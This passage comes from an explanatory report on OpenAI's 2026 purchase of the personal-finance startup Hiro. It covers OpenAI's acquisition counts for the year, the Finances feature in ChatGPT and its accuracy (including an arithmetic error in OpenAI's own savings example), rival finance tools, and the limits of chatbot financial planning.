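Later events favor the first explanation. On 15 May, a month after the announcement, OpenAI released Finances in ChatGPT, which lets US users link their accounts and ask questions about their money. This consumer tool was the first related product to appear, although SiliconANGLE had said that such a tool might not be the first priority. Bloch's FinRegLab listing also supports the first explanation.

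Work on that feature had probably begun before the deal was announced, because a month is very little time to design, test and release software that handles bank data. The timing therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI bought Hiro to build it. OpenAI may have wanted Hiro's team to help finish the feature or to build what came next.

Simo's warning to avoid side quests may also have been narrower than SiliconANGLE assumed. Closing the app and keeping the team would be consistent with it if OpenAI saw personal finance as part of its main product. A feature inside ChatGPT can use the chatbot's existing customers, payment system and support staff, while a separate Hiro app would have needed its own.

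The two explanations are also compatible. Hiro's checkable arithmetic would be useful to a company's finance department, though the team's knowledge of household taxes and retirement accounts would be less useful there. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to serve professionals, a team that had built software for analysts would have been a more natural choice.

TechCrunch suggested another possible reason in the report that BusinessGhana reposted, which was that OpenAI might have wanted to appeal to users of OpenClaw, an AI agent that TechCrunch described as popular for automated stock trading. Many OpenClaw users preferred Claude to OpenAI's models. Bloch had used OpenClaw to build his own trading agent, RoboBuffett.

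This is the weakest of the three explanations. RoboBuffett seems to have been Bloch's personal project, and Hiro did not trade for its users. OpenAI would hardly need to buy a ten-person planning company to attract people who write trading software. TechCrunch offered the idea only as a possibility.

### Could the purchase pay for itself?

OpenAI spends more than it earns, and even a small acquisition adds to its costs before it brings in any money. Hiro could help raise revenue if better financial features persuade people to start paying for ChatGPT or keep existing subscribers from leaving. Those features might also make businesses more willing to trust OpenAI's models with figures.

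A rough calculation suggests that OpenAI would need relatively few extra subscriptions to recover the purchase price. If it paid $20 million, the top of Cooley GO's old range for a team of ten, it would need about 83,000 people to each pay $20 a month for one extra year. The real number would be higher, because OpenAI also has to pay for those customers' computing power and the team's salaries. If the price was closer to what Digit sold for, OpenAI would need almost 900,000 such customers.

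Even OpenAI would struggle to measure the return on the deal. Someone who subscribes after trying the finance feature might have subscribed anyway, and if the feature was already under way, OpenAI would have to guess how much Hiro's team improved it or sped it up. OpenAI has not published an estimate of what the deal has earned. The value also depends on Hiro's staff staying. If they stayed only as long as the average acquired employee in Ng and Stuart's study, most would be gone by early 2028.

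## Was Hiro OpenAI's seventh acquisition of 2026?

Hiro comes ninth on a list of every OpenAI deal known to have been announced in 2026 by 13 April, though some accounts call it the company's seventh acquisition of the year. OpenAI announces some purchases itself and leaves founders to announce others, so a few are easy to miss. Writers also disagree about what counts as an acquisition.

FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI's Holding Company Model Signals Shift* gives the number seven, but it is an unsigned commentary that does not list the deals. Pipeline Road's *OpenAI's 2026 Acquisitions Approach 2025 Levels* had already counted six by late March, using data from Crunchbase, a database of startups and their investors. OpenAI then bought the talk show TBPN on 2 April, which would make Hiro the eighth. The software company Cirrus Labs also announced that it was joining OpenAI, six days before Hiro did. Another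 report, on 14 April, said only that OpenAI had made "at least six" acquisitions that year.

### The deals up to Hiro

| | Announced or first reported (2026) | Company or project | What it made | What became of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By 9 January | Convogo | Software that wrote reports for executive coaches | Closed |
| 2 | By 13 January | Torch Health | App that combined a person's medical records | Folded into ChatGPT Health |
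| 3 | January | Crixet | Editor for LaTeX, a system for typesetting scientific papers | Turned into Prism, OpenAI's writing tool for scientists |
| 4 | February | OpenClaw | Open-source AI agent | Stayed open source |
| 5 | 9 March | Promptfoo | Security tests for AI systems | Open-source version to continue, technology to join OpenAI's business platform |
| 6 | 19 March | Astral | Tools for Python programmers | Open-source tools to continue |
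| 7 | 2 April | TBPN | Daily live show about technology | Show to continue without its advertising business |
| 8 | 7 April | Cirrus Labs | Tools for testing and running software | Testing service to close on 1 June, several other tools to become freer to use |
| 9 | 13 April | Hiro | Household financial planner | Closed |

The February deal in Crunchbase's count is OpenClaw, which Pipeline Road described as an acqui-hire of the agent and its creator. There was hardly a company to buy. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI, and the software remained free for anyone to use.

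Convogo is another borderline case. Crunchbase counted it as an acquisition, but Storyboard18's *OpenAI acquires Convogo team in latest acqui-hire move* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said OpenAI was hiring the team but not acquiring Convogo's technology or intellectual property.

Torch, the closest parallel to Hiro, gathered private records that people would otherwise have to collect from several places, and OpenAI moved that work into ChatGPT. OpenAI reportedly paid about $100 million for Torch (Malik, 2026, *OpenAI’s Torch Acquisition Adds To A Busy M&A Push*). If that figure is right, it is another reason to think Hiro may have cost more than the usual range.

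### Why the totals differ

FoxxeLabs could have arrived at seven in several ways. Most likely, it added Hiro to Crunchbase's count of six and missed TBPN and Cirrus Labs. It lists coding, security, developer tools and personal agents as the areas OpenAI had bought into, but not media.

Counting only purchases of companies could also give seven, if Convogo and OpenClaw are left out. Counting only completed deals would make Hiro seventh if the Promptfoo and Astral purchases had not closed by 13 April and all the others had. Both were still incomplete when OpenAI announced them (OpenAI, 2026; Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Acquire Startup Astral, Expanding Push Into Coding*, 2026).

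The number of acquisitions can depend on whether the count covers announced or completed deals. A count of announcements could have included OpenAI's planned $3 billion purchase of Windsurf, which made a coding tool, even though the deal collapsed in July 2025.

Some deals also become public months later. On 7 August, Ahmed Beshry, the founder of NextSlide, which made software that turned notes or documents into presentations, revealed that OpenAI had bought the company earlier in the year. He said its team was now helping to build ChatGPT (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Picks Up AI Presentation Creator NextSlide* (2026)). He did not say when the sale took place, but if it came before the Hiro deal, Hiro was at least the tenth purchase of the year, which nobody outside the companies could have known in April.

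Databases can disagree even about older deals. Crunchbase listed 11 OpenAI acquisitions by the end of 2025, eight of them from that year. Mergr's *OpenAI Mergers & Acquisitions* listed only five. PitchBook counted Convogo as OpenAI's ninth acquisition in roughly a year, which matches Crunchbase's eight for 2025 plus Convogo.

These totals are a poor guide to how much OpenAI was spending. Crunchbase's 2025 count includes OpenAI's $6.5 billion purchase of the hardware company io, which adds one to the total, just as buying a startup with a handful of employees would.

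### Which products survived?

The products most likely to survive were free tools for programmers. Charlie Marsh, Astral's founder, said in OpenAI's announcement that his team would keep developing its open-source tools as part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI made a similar promise about Promptfoo's open-source project and planned to build Promptfoo's security tests into Frontier, its platform for businesses that use AI agents.

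OpenAI would have gained little by closing these tools. Anyone can copy open-source code and keep developing it, and programmers who relied on the tools might have become less willing to use Codex. Hiro's users did not have that option because they could not run the planner themselves.

Cirrus Labs said it would stop charging license fees for tools such as Tart, which runs virtual copies of macOS, and release them on more permissive terms. But in *Cirrus Labs is joining OpenAI*, Cabana (2026) warned customers that the tools would no longer have a dedicated team. Cirrus CI, the company's service for automatically testing code, was to shut down.

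TBPN is the exception, because OpenAI kept the product but gave up the income. The show was profitable, with about $5 million in advertising revenue expected in 2025 and a target of $15 million for 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*, which cited The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI evidently wanted the show for other reasons. In a message to staff published by OpenAI (2026), Fidji Simo said the show would help create a constructive conversation about AI and that its hosts would also work on OpenAI's marketing.

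Simo promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. But its team reports to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, and the show covers OpenAI and its competitors. Axios questioned whether executives from rival companies would still appear.

OpenAI had already discontinued the earlier acquisitions Context.ai, Crossing Minds and Roi, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. It had integrated others, including Sky, an AI interface for Mac computers, and Statsig, which companies use to test changes to their products.

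Hiro's users had an unusually short time to adjust, with only a week before the app closed. Customers of Cirrus CI got nearly eight weeks. When the database company Instant joined OpenAI in August, it told customers that its cloud service would run until 31 August 2027. Other people had built apps on Instant's databases, so closing it within a week would have broken their products too, while households that used Hiro could go back to a spreadsheet.

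### Roi, the finance app OpenAI bought first

Hiro was the second personal finance startup OpenAI had bought in just over six months, after Roi. Sujith Vishwajith and Chip Davis, who had both worked at Airbnb, founded Roi in January 2022. They raised $3.6 million the following year in a round led by the venture capital firm Spark Capital, according to Shapefin's *OpenAI Acquires Investment AI Platform Roi; CEO Sujith Vishwajith to Join OpenAI*.

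According to TeckNexus, Roi's app brought together a user's stocks, cryptocurrency, property and other assets, and an AI companion gave advice about them. Vishwajith wrote that they had started Roi to make investing accessible to everyone (quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Buys Personal Finance App Roi*). Hiro had a similar ambition but concentrated on long-term planning.

Vishwajith announced the sale on 3 October 2025, and the app closed 12 days later. He was the only one of Roi's four employees to join OpenAI, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI acquires Roi to support personalised consumer AI efforts*, which cited TechCrunch. The Decoder's *OpenAI has acquired AI finance startup "Roi"* also reported that only he joined. Neither OpenAI nor Roi disclosed the price.

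EMARKETER's *OpenAI hires a startup's staff to advance its personal finance capabilities* mentioned Roi as a precedent for Hiro. The two deals look alike to customers, since each app closed within two weeks of the announcement. But OpenAI took on Hiro's whole team and only one person from Roi.

That difference makes Hiro better evidence than Roi that OpenAI wanted to build a finance product. The Paypers and The Decoder both connected the Roi deal with a broader interest in personalized AI for consumers. One founder could have worked on that in almost any part of ChatGPT, but a whole team of planning specialists would be harder to place outside finance.

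### How many by December?

OpenAI has made at least 18 acquisitions in 2026 as of early December. This total combines the six that Crunchbase counted through March with the deals that companies or news outlets have reported since. It covers every case in which OpenAI or its deployment arm, which helps businesses use AI, bought a company or took on its team, including deals that had not closed when OpenAI announced them.

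Nine of the 18 came to light after Hiro, including NextSlide and Instant. Two others were also for programmers:

- Ona (11 June) provides secure cloud workspaces where a coding agent can keep working for hours or days, even after the user closes their laptop. The deal needed regulatory approval, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Plans Ona Purchase to Transform Coding Agents* (2026).
- Pierre Computer Company (4 November) stores code written by AI agents. Codex already used two of its open-source libraries, one for browsing files and one for showing what has changed in them, as OpenAI noted in its announcement.

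OpenAI planned to keep Pierre's libraries open source and add the features of Pierre's paid storage service to Codex, according to *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer* (Deutscher, 2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026) reported that customers could keep using the storage service after the sale while OpenAI added those features. The deal still needed regulatory approval, and the two companies would remain separate until it closed.

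OpenAI's deployment arm accounts for two more acquisitions. Dina (2026) reported in July, in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*, that the arm was buying Northslope, which helps businesses apply AI, and that this was the arm's second purchase since May.

The other three acquisitions are further from OpenAI's existing products. In September OpenAI reportedly paid more than $300 million for Glass Imaging, which develops AI for cameras (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly buys AI camera startup Glass Imaging for more than $300M*). In October it bought Orchestra Bio, whose AI agents help pharmaceutical companies manage drug development (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*). OpenAI said it would combine Orchestra's team and technology with Rosalind, its AI models and tools for life sciences research.

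The most recent acquisition is Odessia, a travel startup that relied heavily on AI agents for its own work, including customer support and legal tasks. Kervin (2026) reported the deal on 11 November in *OpenAI acquires Odessia, a travel startup built with AI agents*.

The true total is probably higher than 18, since NextSlide is unlikely to be the only small purchase that OpenAI did not announce at the time. A stricter rule that excluded Convogo, OpenClaw and the deployment arm's two purchases, for example, would lower the count of 18 to 14, still well above Crunchbase's count of eight for the whole of 2025.

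### Was OpenAI moving from models into applications?

FoxxeLabs argued that the purchases were turning OpenAI from a "single-model provider" into a diversified holding company. TeckNexus had similarly taken the Roi deal as a sign that OpenAI was shifting from selling access to its models toward consumer apps that bring in revenue.

The 2026 list gives this some support. None of the companies named on it was known mainly for developing large language models, and most made software for a particular job. The closest OpenAI came to buying a company for model development was its December 2025 purchase of Neptune.ai. According to Mergr, Neptune.ai's software lets researchers monitor a model during training and find faults.

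But OpenAI develops its models itself, so its acquisitions are a poor guide to how much effort it puts into them. It also had a very successful application, ChatGPT, long before these deals. The companies it bought in 2023 and 2024 didn't develop models either. Rockset, for example, made database software, and Multi made a screen-sharing tool. The clearest change is in the number of deals, which rose from three in 2023 and 2024 combined to eight in 2025 and at least 18 in 2026.

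OpenAI could easily afford these acquisitions. It announced a $122 billion funding round the same week it bought TBPN, and the reported price of Glass Imaging was about 0.25% of that sum. Its rival Anthropic had made only one acquisition in 2026 by late March and two in 2025, according to Pipeline Road.

"Applications" is also a broad label for what OpenAI bought. Six of the 18 deals (Promptfoo, Astral, Cirrus Labs, Ona, Instant and Pierre) were for companies that make tools for software developers. Most companies on the list sold mainly to businesses or professionals, though Hiro and Torch were exceptions. Axios reported that OpenAI's turn toward business products also meant winding down consumer experiments such as its video app Sora.

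## What did OpenAI release after the Hiro team arrived?

OpenAI released Finances in ChatGPT on 15 May 2026, 32 days after the Hiro announcement. US users can link it to their bank, card, investment and loan accounts. OpenAI first offered it as a preview to subscribers to ChatGPT's most expensive consumer plan, then opened it to free users in October.

More than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about budgets, investments and similar matters, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced the feature. They got generic advice unless they typed in their own figures.

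### How it works

To connect accounts, a user opens the Finances page from ChatGPT's sidebar or types "@Finances, connect my accounts" in a chat. ChatGPT then sends them to Plaid, where they find their bank, sign in and choose which accounts to share before returning to ChatGPT.

Because Plaid already connects to banks, OpenAI does not have to build a separate connection to each one. Plaid links to more than 12,000 financial institutions, and over 9,000 apps and services use it, according to OpenAI's help page *Finances in ChatGPT*. Through Plaid, ChatGPT can see balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers. Its access is read-only, so it cannot pay bills, move money or trade.

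Banks differ in how much data they share. Some provide balances but leave out older transactions, interest rates or payment due dates. A link can stop working when a bank requires a new password or a security code. Finances may then keep showing data from the last successful update, so users need to check the date before relying on a balance.

Once a user links their accounts, ChatGPT usually takes a few minutes to copy the data and sort the transactions into categories such as groceries and transportation. It then builds a dashboard that can show monthly spending, subscriptions, upcoming bills, the mix of investments and changes in the user's net worth, depending on the accounts.

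ChatGPT can sort transactions incorrectly. If someone buys $1,000 of furniture with a credit card and later pays off the card from their checking account, ChatGPT might count both payments and show $2,000 of spending on the dashboard. OpenAI warns that card payments, transfers and reimbursements can distort the totals in this way. Users can ask which transactions ChatGPT counted, correct the mistakes and tell it to remember the corrections.

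Bank data also leaves out a lot. It might show that someone pays $2,400 in rent, but not that their partner owes them half. Users can tell ChatGPT details like this, and it can save them as "financial memories", which it uses in later conversations about money. OpenAI's examples include a loan from the user's parents and a plan to buy a car next year. Hiro's chatbot had gathered the same kind of detail when it set up a plan.

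The model answers the user's questions from the linked data and these memories, and it may cite the data it used. It can combine data from several accounts to, for example, add up everything a user spent on a vacation, including charges on different credit cards, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI previews personal finance features in ChatGPT Pro* (2026).

### One question, answered twice

OpenAI illustrated the feature with a user who asks for help saving a little more over the next few months. Without linked accounts, ChatGPT could not see what the user spent money on and gave standard advice, such as ordering less takeout, canceling unused subscriptions and moving money into savings every payday.

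Once the accounts were linked, ChatGPT based its plan on the user's spending between 1 February and 9 May, which included about $1,620 on dining and drinks. It proposed a spending limit for most categories and estimated that the plan would save about $705 a month. It then suggested moving $500 a month into savings automatically.

The second answer is much more specific, but the savings do not follow from the limits. Spending $1,620 over those 98 days works out to about $500 a month, so a limit of $450 would save about $50. ChatGPT put the saving at $200. Most of the other categories have the same problem:

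| | Average monthly spending | Proposed monthly limit | Saving the limit would produce | Saving in ChatGPT's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining and drinks | $500 | $450 | $50 | $200 |
| Shopping | $390 | $300 | $90 | $200 |
| Transportation | $450 | $400 | $50 | $150 |
| Groceries and household | $670 | $540 to $650 | $20 to $130 | $125 |
| Subscriptions | $130 | None (cancel one or two) | $30 | $30 |
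| Total | | | $240 to $350 | $705 |

Based on these averages, the plan would save at most about half of what ChatGPT estimated. A user who set up the $500 transfer could be at least $150 short each month, unless they already had money to spare. The gap would be smaller if the user's spending varied a lot, because a limit saves more in an expensive month.

OpenAI may have edited this example for its announcement, and one answer is weak evidence of the feature's general accuracy. Still, Hiro's design was meant to prevent this kind of mistake. Ordinary program code that subtracted each limit from the user's average spending would have produced the smaller figures.

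### From the Pro plan to the free one

ChatGPT has a free plan and several paid ones for individuals, of which Go is the cheapest. Plus costs $20 a month, according to TechRadar's *I’ve been using ChatGPT to keep my spending in check*, and Pro costs much more.

Reports differed on the price of Pro when Finances came out. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account* put it at $200 a month, while Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI, cited the technology site 9to5Mac for $100. Both could be right, because OpenAI has sold more than one version of Pro. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) from October mention plans named Pro 100, Pro 200 and Pro 500, presumably after their monthly prices in dollars.

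OpenAI first released the feature to Pro subscribers on the web and iPhones because it wanted to learn from a smaller group. On 25 June it announced that the feature was also available to Plus subscribers and on Android. Tech Dev Notes' *2026-06-26 Release Notes Summary* (2026) describes the same expansion.

OpenAI began rolling out Finances to Free and Go users on 2 October, according to the Finnish version of its release notes, *Julkaisutiedot* (2026). On 12 November it extended Finances to ChatGPT's Mac app, according to a Chinese news report, Sina's *Mac版ChatGPT新增“财务”入口* (2026). The feature remains available only in the US.

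The October expansion probably did more than the May launch for Hiro's stated goal of reaching a much broader audience. Even at $100 a month, Pro makes little sense for someone who mainly wants help with a budget. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people have linked their accounts, so it is hard to tell how many of the 200 million who asked about money were willing to share their bank data.

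### Credit scores from Experian

By mid-November users could also link their credit report from Experian, one of the three main US companies that keep records of how people repay their debts. People can use this connection without Plaid, and Plaid without it. After the user fills out Experian's identity form, Experian shares the report and a credit score between 300 and 850 with ChatGPT. Checking the score this way does not lower it.

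The credit score in ChatGPT may differ from the one a bank sees because it is a VantageScore 3.0, which only some lenders use. ChatGPT updates the score and report once a month. Someone who has just paid off a $3,000 card balance might see a zero balance in their bank data but $3,000 in their credit report until the lender reports the payment and Experian updates the file. ChatGPT can explain the difference, but it cannot dispute an error or freeze the user's credit.

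Experian also has an app in ChatGPT that lets its UK customers check their credit scores, as PYMNTS's *Experian Lets UK Consumers Check Credit Through ChatGPT* (2026) reported in August. That app is not part of Finances.

### Has the Intuit link launched?

In May OpenAI also described plans to let users act on financial advice with the help of Intuit, which owns TurboTax and the credit service Credit Karma. A user who asked for a credit card recommendation could see their chances of approval and apply inside ChatGPT. Someone who asked about the tax on a stock sale could get an estimate and book a session with a tax expert. OpenAI said that support for Intuit in Finances was "coming soon".

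It does not seem to have arrived by mid-November, when OpenAI's help page listed only Plaid and Experian as connections and still ruled out opening accounts and filing taxes.

But users could already do some of these things through separate Intuit apps in ChatGPT. OpenAI and Intuit had announced a multi-year partnership in November 2025, five months before the Hiro deal. It included an agreement worth more than $100 million to expand Intuit's use of OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI (2025). Two days after the announcement, Intuit executives told investors that consumers could access its services through ChatGPT starting the next day, Customer Experience Dive reported.

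Intuit has since confirmed that the apps are live for US users with Free, Plus and Pro accounts. Its announcement is undated but probably came out in early 2026, because it shows an estimated refund for the 2025 tax year. The TurboTax app can estimate a refund and book a tax expert. The Credit Karma app suggests cards and loans that the user is more likely to get.

These apps still don't seem to be connected to Finances. A user who has linked a brokerage account can ask Finances about selling a stock, but would probably have to open the TurboTax app and enter the details there to get a tax estimate. Intuit says its customers' data stays within its own apps, which may make the two harder to combine.

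OpenAI already had a partnership with Intuit, which also makes it less likely that OpenAI bought Hiro for its tax calculator. Intuit's TurboTax handles far more situations than Hiro's "mini TurboTax" needed to.

### ChatGPT Wallet

On 13 November OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets AI agents buy things for users by card. Finances, by contrast, reads account data and cannot spend money.

The agents, which OpenAI calls dots, can research a product and prepare the purchase. The user then reviews the items and total, picks a card and approves the payment with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). ChatGPT Wallet pays with a token, a code that stands in for the card number, so the agent never receives the card details. Wallet was first available to Pro subscribers in the US with a US-issued Visa,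 Mastercard or American Express card.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) emphasizes that every purchase requires a security check. But OpenAI expects people to delegate more of their buying over time, and card networks are also interested in this. In June, *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reported on Visa's support for agents that pay without human approval.

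Nothing public connects Hiro's team to Wallet, although one of the prototypes that Hiro abandoned did pay bills.

### What rivals released

The AI search company Perplexity began letting consumers link their checking, savings, credit card and brokerage accounts through Plaid on 14 May, one day before OpenAI did, The Next Web reported. Like OpenAI at the time, Perplexity offered this only to paying subscribers.

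Google's Gemini chatbot can analyze a user's spending through Google Wallet, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*. Anthropic began rolling out its own feature, Claude Personal Finance, on 5 November. It also uses Plaid with read-only access and can see up to two years of transactions. It can compare spending between months, identify upcoming bills and flag duplicate charges.

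Anthropic's feature cannot access investment holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026), and only US subscribers to the Pro, Max and Ultra plans can use it. ChatGPT users can ask about their investments and no longer need a subscription to do so.

OpenAI has also released ChatGPT for Financial Services, a separate product for banks and investment firms that it unveiled on 10 September. Firms can connect it to data from companies such as Bloomberg and FactSet and use it to compare a takeover target with its competitors or draft a presentation, according to *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* (Forlini, 2026).

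This is close to what SiliconANGLE had expected OpenAI to do with Hiro's expertise. But OpenAI said it worked with the bank Morgan Stanley and the investment advisory firm Evercore to choose the main features, and Forlini's report does not mention Hiro.

### How much did Hiro's team contribute?

OpenAI has said little about what the Hiro team contributed to Finances. When the feature launched, OpenAI said the team's financial expertise had been useful but did not say whether the team had built the whole feature, according to TechCrunch's report, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for personal finance, will let you connect bank accounts*. OpenAI's own announcement does not mention Hiro or name anyone who worked on the feature. Neither OpenAI nor Bloch appears to have given a fuller account since.

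The Next Web also wrote in May that OpenAI had described the purchase as an acqui-hire. That would confirm what reporters inferred in April, but the article does not quote OpenAI on this point and may be repeating TechCrunch's label.

The preparations for the launch also suggest that work on Finances began before the deal. By 15 May OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to Plaid, worked with more than 50 finance professionals to test the answers, and let some Pro subscribers try the feature. One subscriber said it had helped him plan how to pay off his mortgage. Hiro's small team, which was also closing its own app, could hardly have done all this in a month, though some of its members may have started working with OpenAI before the announcement.

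OpenAI's choice of spokesperson is a much weaker clue. The Miami Herald noted that Ty Geri, a product lead at OpenAI, spoke to Bloomberg about the feature's read-only access. Bloch would have been an obvious person to present Finances if he had been in charge of it, but he had only just arrived.

Finances is not much like Hiro's app, which centered on its 45-year forecast. It mostly shows past spending, current balances and upcoming bills. It can help with plans, and OpenAI's launch images included a five-year plan for buying a home, but OpenAI does not list a long-term forecast or a built-in tax calculator among its functions. In this respect, Finances is closer to the early Hiro prototype that answered questions about spending.

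Both products apparently used Plaid, and both let users describe parts of their finances that no bank could supply. But many budgeting apps use Plaid, and asking users for missing information is an obvious feature for a chatbot. Perplexity also released a similar account link a day earlier without Hiro's help, so OpenAI did not need to buy a startup for the basic feature.

Hiro's staff most likely joined a project already well under way and helped to improve it. They knew what people ask about their money and where language models make mistakes. In a few weeks, they could have used that knowledge to test answers or decide what the feature should say about debt and retirement.

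The Hiro team may have had more influence on what OpenAI has released since. By November, Finances users could set savings goals, compare ways of paying off debt and get weekly updates, according to Sina. These features are somewhat closer to planning, but any team working on personal finance might have added them. A long-term forecast that users could check line by line would be much stronger evidence of Hiro's influence, but OpenAI has not announced one.

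## How well can a chatbot plan a person's finances?

The most detailed independent study found that a chatbot's advice on saving and investing is mostly sensible. Nobody has yet shown that people who get such advice end up better off.

A chatbot planning a person's finances can make arithmetic errors, work from wrong or incomplete figures, or misjudge what the person wants and how much risk they can take. Software can remove most arithmetic errors, but the other two problems are harder to fix and harder for users to notice.

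### How a chatbot does arithmetic

A language model that does arithmetic as it writes usually gets short calculations right. But a 30-year forecast has dozens of steps, and one early error makes every later figure wrong. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, make fewer of these mistakes.

The model can also use code to do the calculation, as Hiro's did. If no suitable program exists, it can write a short one or a spreadsheet formula, but it still has to use the right formula and figures.

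OpenAI began releasing a feature on 7 October that lets ChatGPT put working calculators inside its answers. OpenAI's help page for Finances doesn't explain which figures in Finances come from code and which come directly from the model.

Code helps only with the steps it carries out. In OpenAI's launch example, ChatGPT added its five separate savings correctly, so a program that did only that addition would have given the same inflated total of $705 a month.

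### How much the rate of return matters

Suppose someone has $10,000 invested and adds $6,000 at the end of each year for 30 years. If the money grows at the same rate *r* every year, they will end up with:

10,000 × (1 + *r*)³⁰ + 6,000 × ((1 + *r*)³⁰ − 1) / *r*

The first part is what the original $10,000 grows to. The second is the total value of the 30 deposits, with the earlier ones growing for longer.

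| | Growth at 5% a year | Growth at 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original $10,000 | $43,000 | $76,000 |
| Yearly deposits | $399,000 | $567,000 |
| Total after 30 years | $442,000 | $643,000 |

Both totals are correct, but they differ by about $201,000, which is more than the $190,000 the person put in. To reach $643,000 at 5%, the person would have to add about $9,000 a year instead of $6,000.

The right rate of return to use depends on what markets do over the next 30 years, so better arithmetic can't determine it. A chatbot can explain that 7% might suit a portfolio of mostly stocks and 5% a more cautious one. It should also mention inflation, because if prices rise by 2.5% a year, they will roughly double in 30 years, and either total would buy about half as much as it would today.

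The model could also choose a slightly wrong formula. If it assumed that the deposits came at the start of each year, the total at 5% would be about $20,000 higher. Code would calculate that total correctly from the wrong formula, and the result would look as believable as the right one.

### How long a card debt lasts

Card debt is easier to forecast because the borrower knows the current interest rate. Suppose someone owes $8,000 on a card that charges 2% a month, and stops using the card. The number of monthly payments they need to clear the debt is:

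−ln(1 − 0.02 × 8,000 / payment) / ln(1.02)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the result includes a fraction, the person makes one more, smaller payment. The person needs 52 payments at $250 a month, or 31 at $350.

Paying 40% more each month makes such a difference because $160 of the first payment goes to interest. A $250 payment reduces the debt by $90 that month, while a $350 payment reduces it by $190. The larger payment also cuts total interest from about $4,900 to $2,800. If the person paid $160 or less, the debt would never shrink and the formula would have no solution.

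The forecast is accurate only if its inputs are. If the bank didn't share the card's interest rate and the model used 1.5% a month instead of the correct 2%, it would forecast 44 payments of $250, eight too few.

The formula also doesn't determine whether they should pay $350. The extra $100 a month saves interest at about 27% a year, which is far more than they could reasonably expect from investing it. But if it leaves them with no cash, they may have to put the next car repair on the card. Someone who might soon lose their job could sensibly pay $250 and keep the other $100 in the bank for a while.

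### What a spreadsheet can reveal

A spreadsheet view like Hiro's makes some mistakes easy to find. For example, OpenAI warns that Finances may count a duplicate of a pending transaction as spending. Someone who bought one $900 flight would probably notice it listed twice, but might not notice that their monthly total was $900 too high.

Missing information is harder to spot. If a user forgets to link an old retirement account, the spreadsheet has no row for it and nothing looks wrong. The user would have to remember the account, or the chatbot would have to ask about it.

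A spreadsheet can also show which growth rate a plan assumes, but not whether that rate is realistic or whether the plan is too risky for the person following it. Someone who would panic and sell after a 30% fall in the stock market should probably hold fewer stocks, even if every calculation in the spreadsheet is correct.

### What OpenAI's score of 79 means

Before the May launch, more than 50 finance professionals helped OpenAI set the criteria for a test of difficult personal finance tasks and graded ChatGPT's answers. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model for Finances at the time, scored 79 out of 100. GPT-5.5 Pro, available to Pro subscribers, scored 82.5.

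OpenAI described each score as a weighted composite of expert-graded quality and accuracy, so 79% and 82.5% are not the shares of answers that were right. If the two parts counted equally, a model could reach 79 with 90 for quality and 68 for accuracy, giving clear, considerate answers that were too often wrong. A model with those two grades reversed would also reach 79, but its answers would be more reliable and less helpful.

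OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the weights or the separate scores for quality and accuracy. It also leaves out the number of tasks, how often the experts agreed, and whether the model had data from linked accounts. Without the number of tasks, it is hard to tell whether the 3.5-point gap between the two models is meaningful.

The results also don't include a human financial planner's score on the same tasks. A score of 79 would be impressive if good planners averaged 80, but worrying if they averaged 95. The tasks were meant to be challenging, so ChatGPT may do better on the ordinary budgeting questions most people ask.

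In its coverage of the launch, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a lower score for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 60% on a test called FinanceAgent. The test measures work such as analyzing companies' earnings reports, so it is a poor guide to how well the model can plan a household's budget.

### Have newer models improved?

OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.5 in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Since October, paying subscribers have used GPT-6 Sol by default, while Free and Go users have used GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presents both as faster and cheaper alternatives to GPT-6 Astra.

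Finances probably uses the same defaults, though its help page doesn't list a model. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, so the default for subscribers may have changed again.

OpenAI does not appear to have published scores for any of these models on its May benchmark. The missing scores matter most for free users, who probably use Luna, a model built partly to keep costs down.

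There is indirect evidence of progress. In August OpenAI updated the previous generation, saying it wanted to make GPT-5.6 Sol more reliable with facts (OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026)). In the company's tests on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026).

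The benefit to users depends on how often the older model made mistakes. If 10% of its answers contained an error, Sol's rate would be about 3%, and if 30% did, Sol's would be nearly 10%. Finances used GPT-5.5 Thinking, a slower model than GPT-5.5 Instant, so its users may have seen a smaller improvement.

OpenAI released another test, *LifeVal*, on 2 November. It measures how well AI helps people complete everyday tasks, including finding childcare, managing finances and dealing with government paperwork. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6% on its 169 tasks, compared with 80.0% for GPT-5.6 and 49.3% for GPT-5.2, according to a Korean summary, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026).

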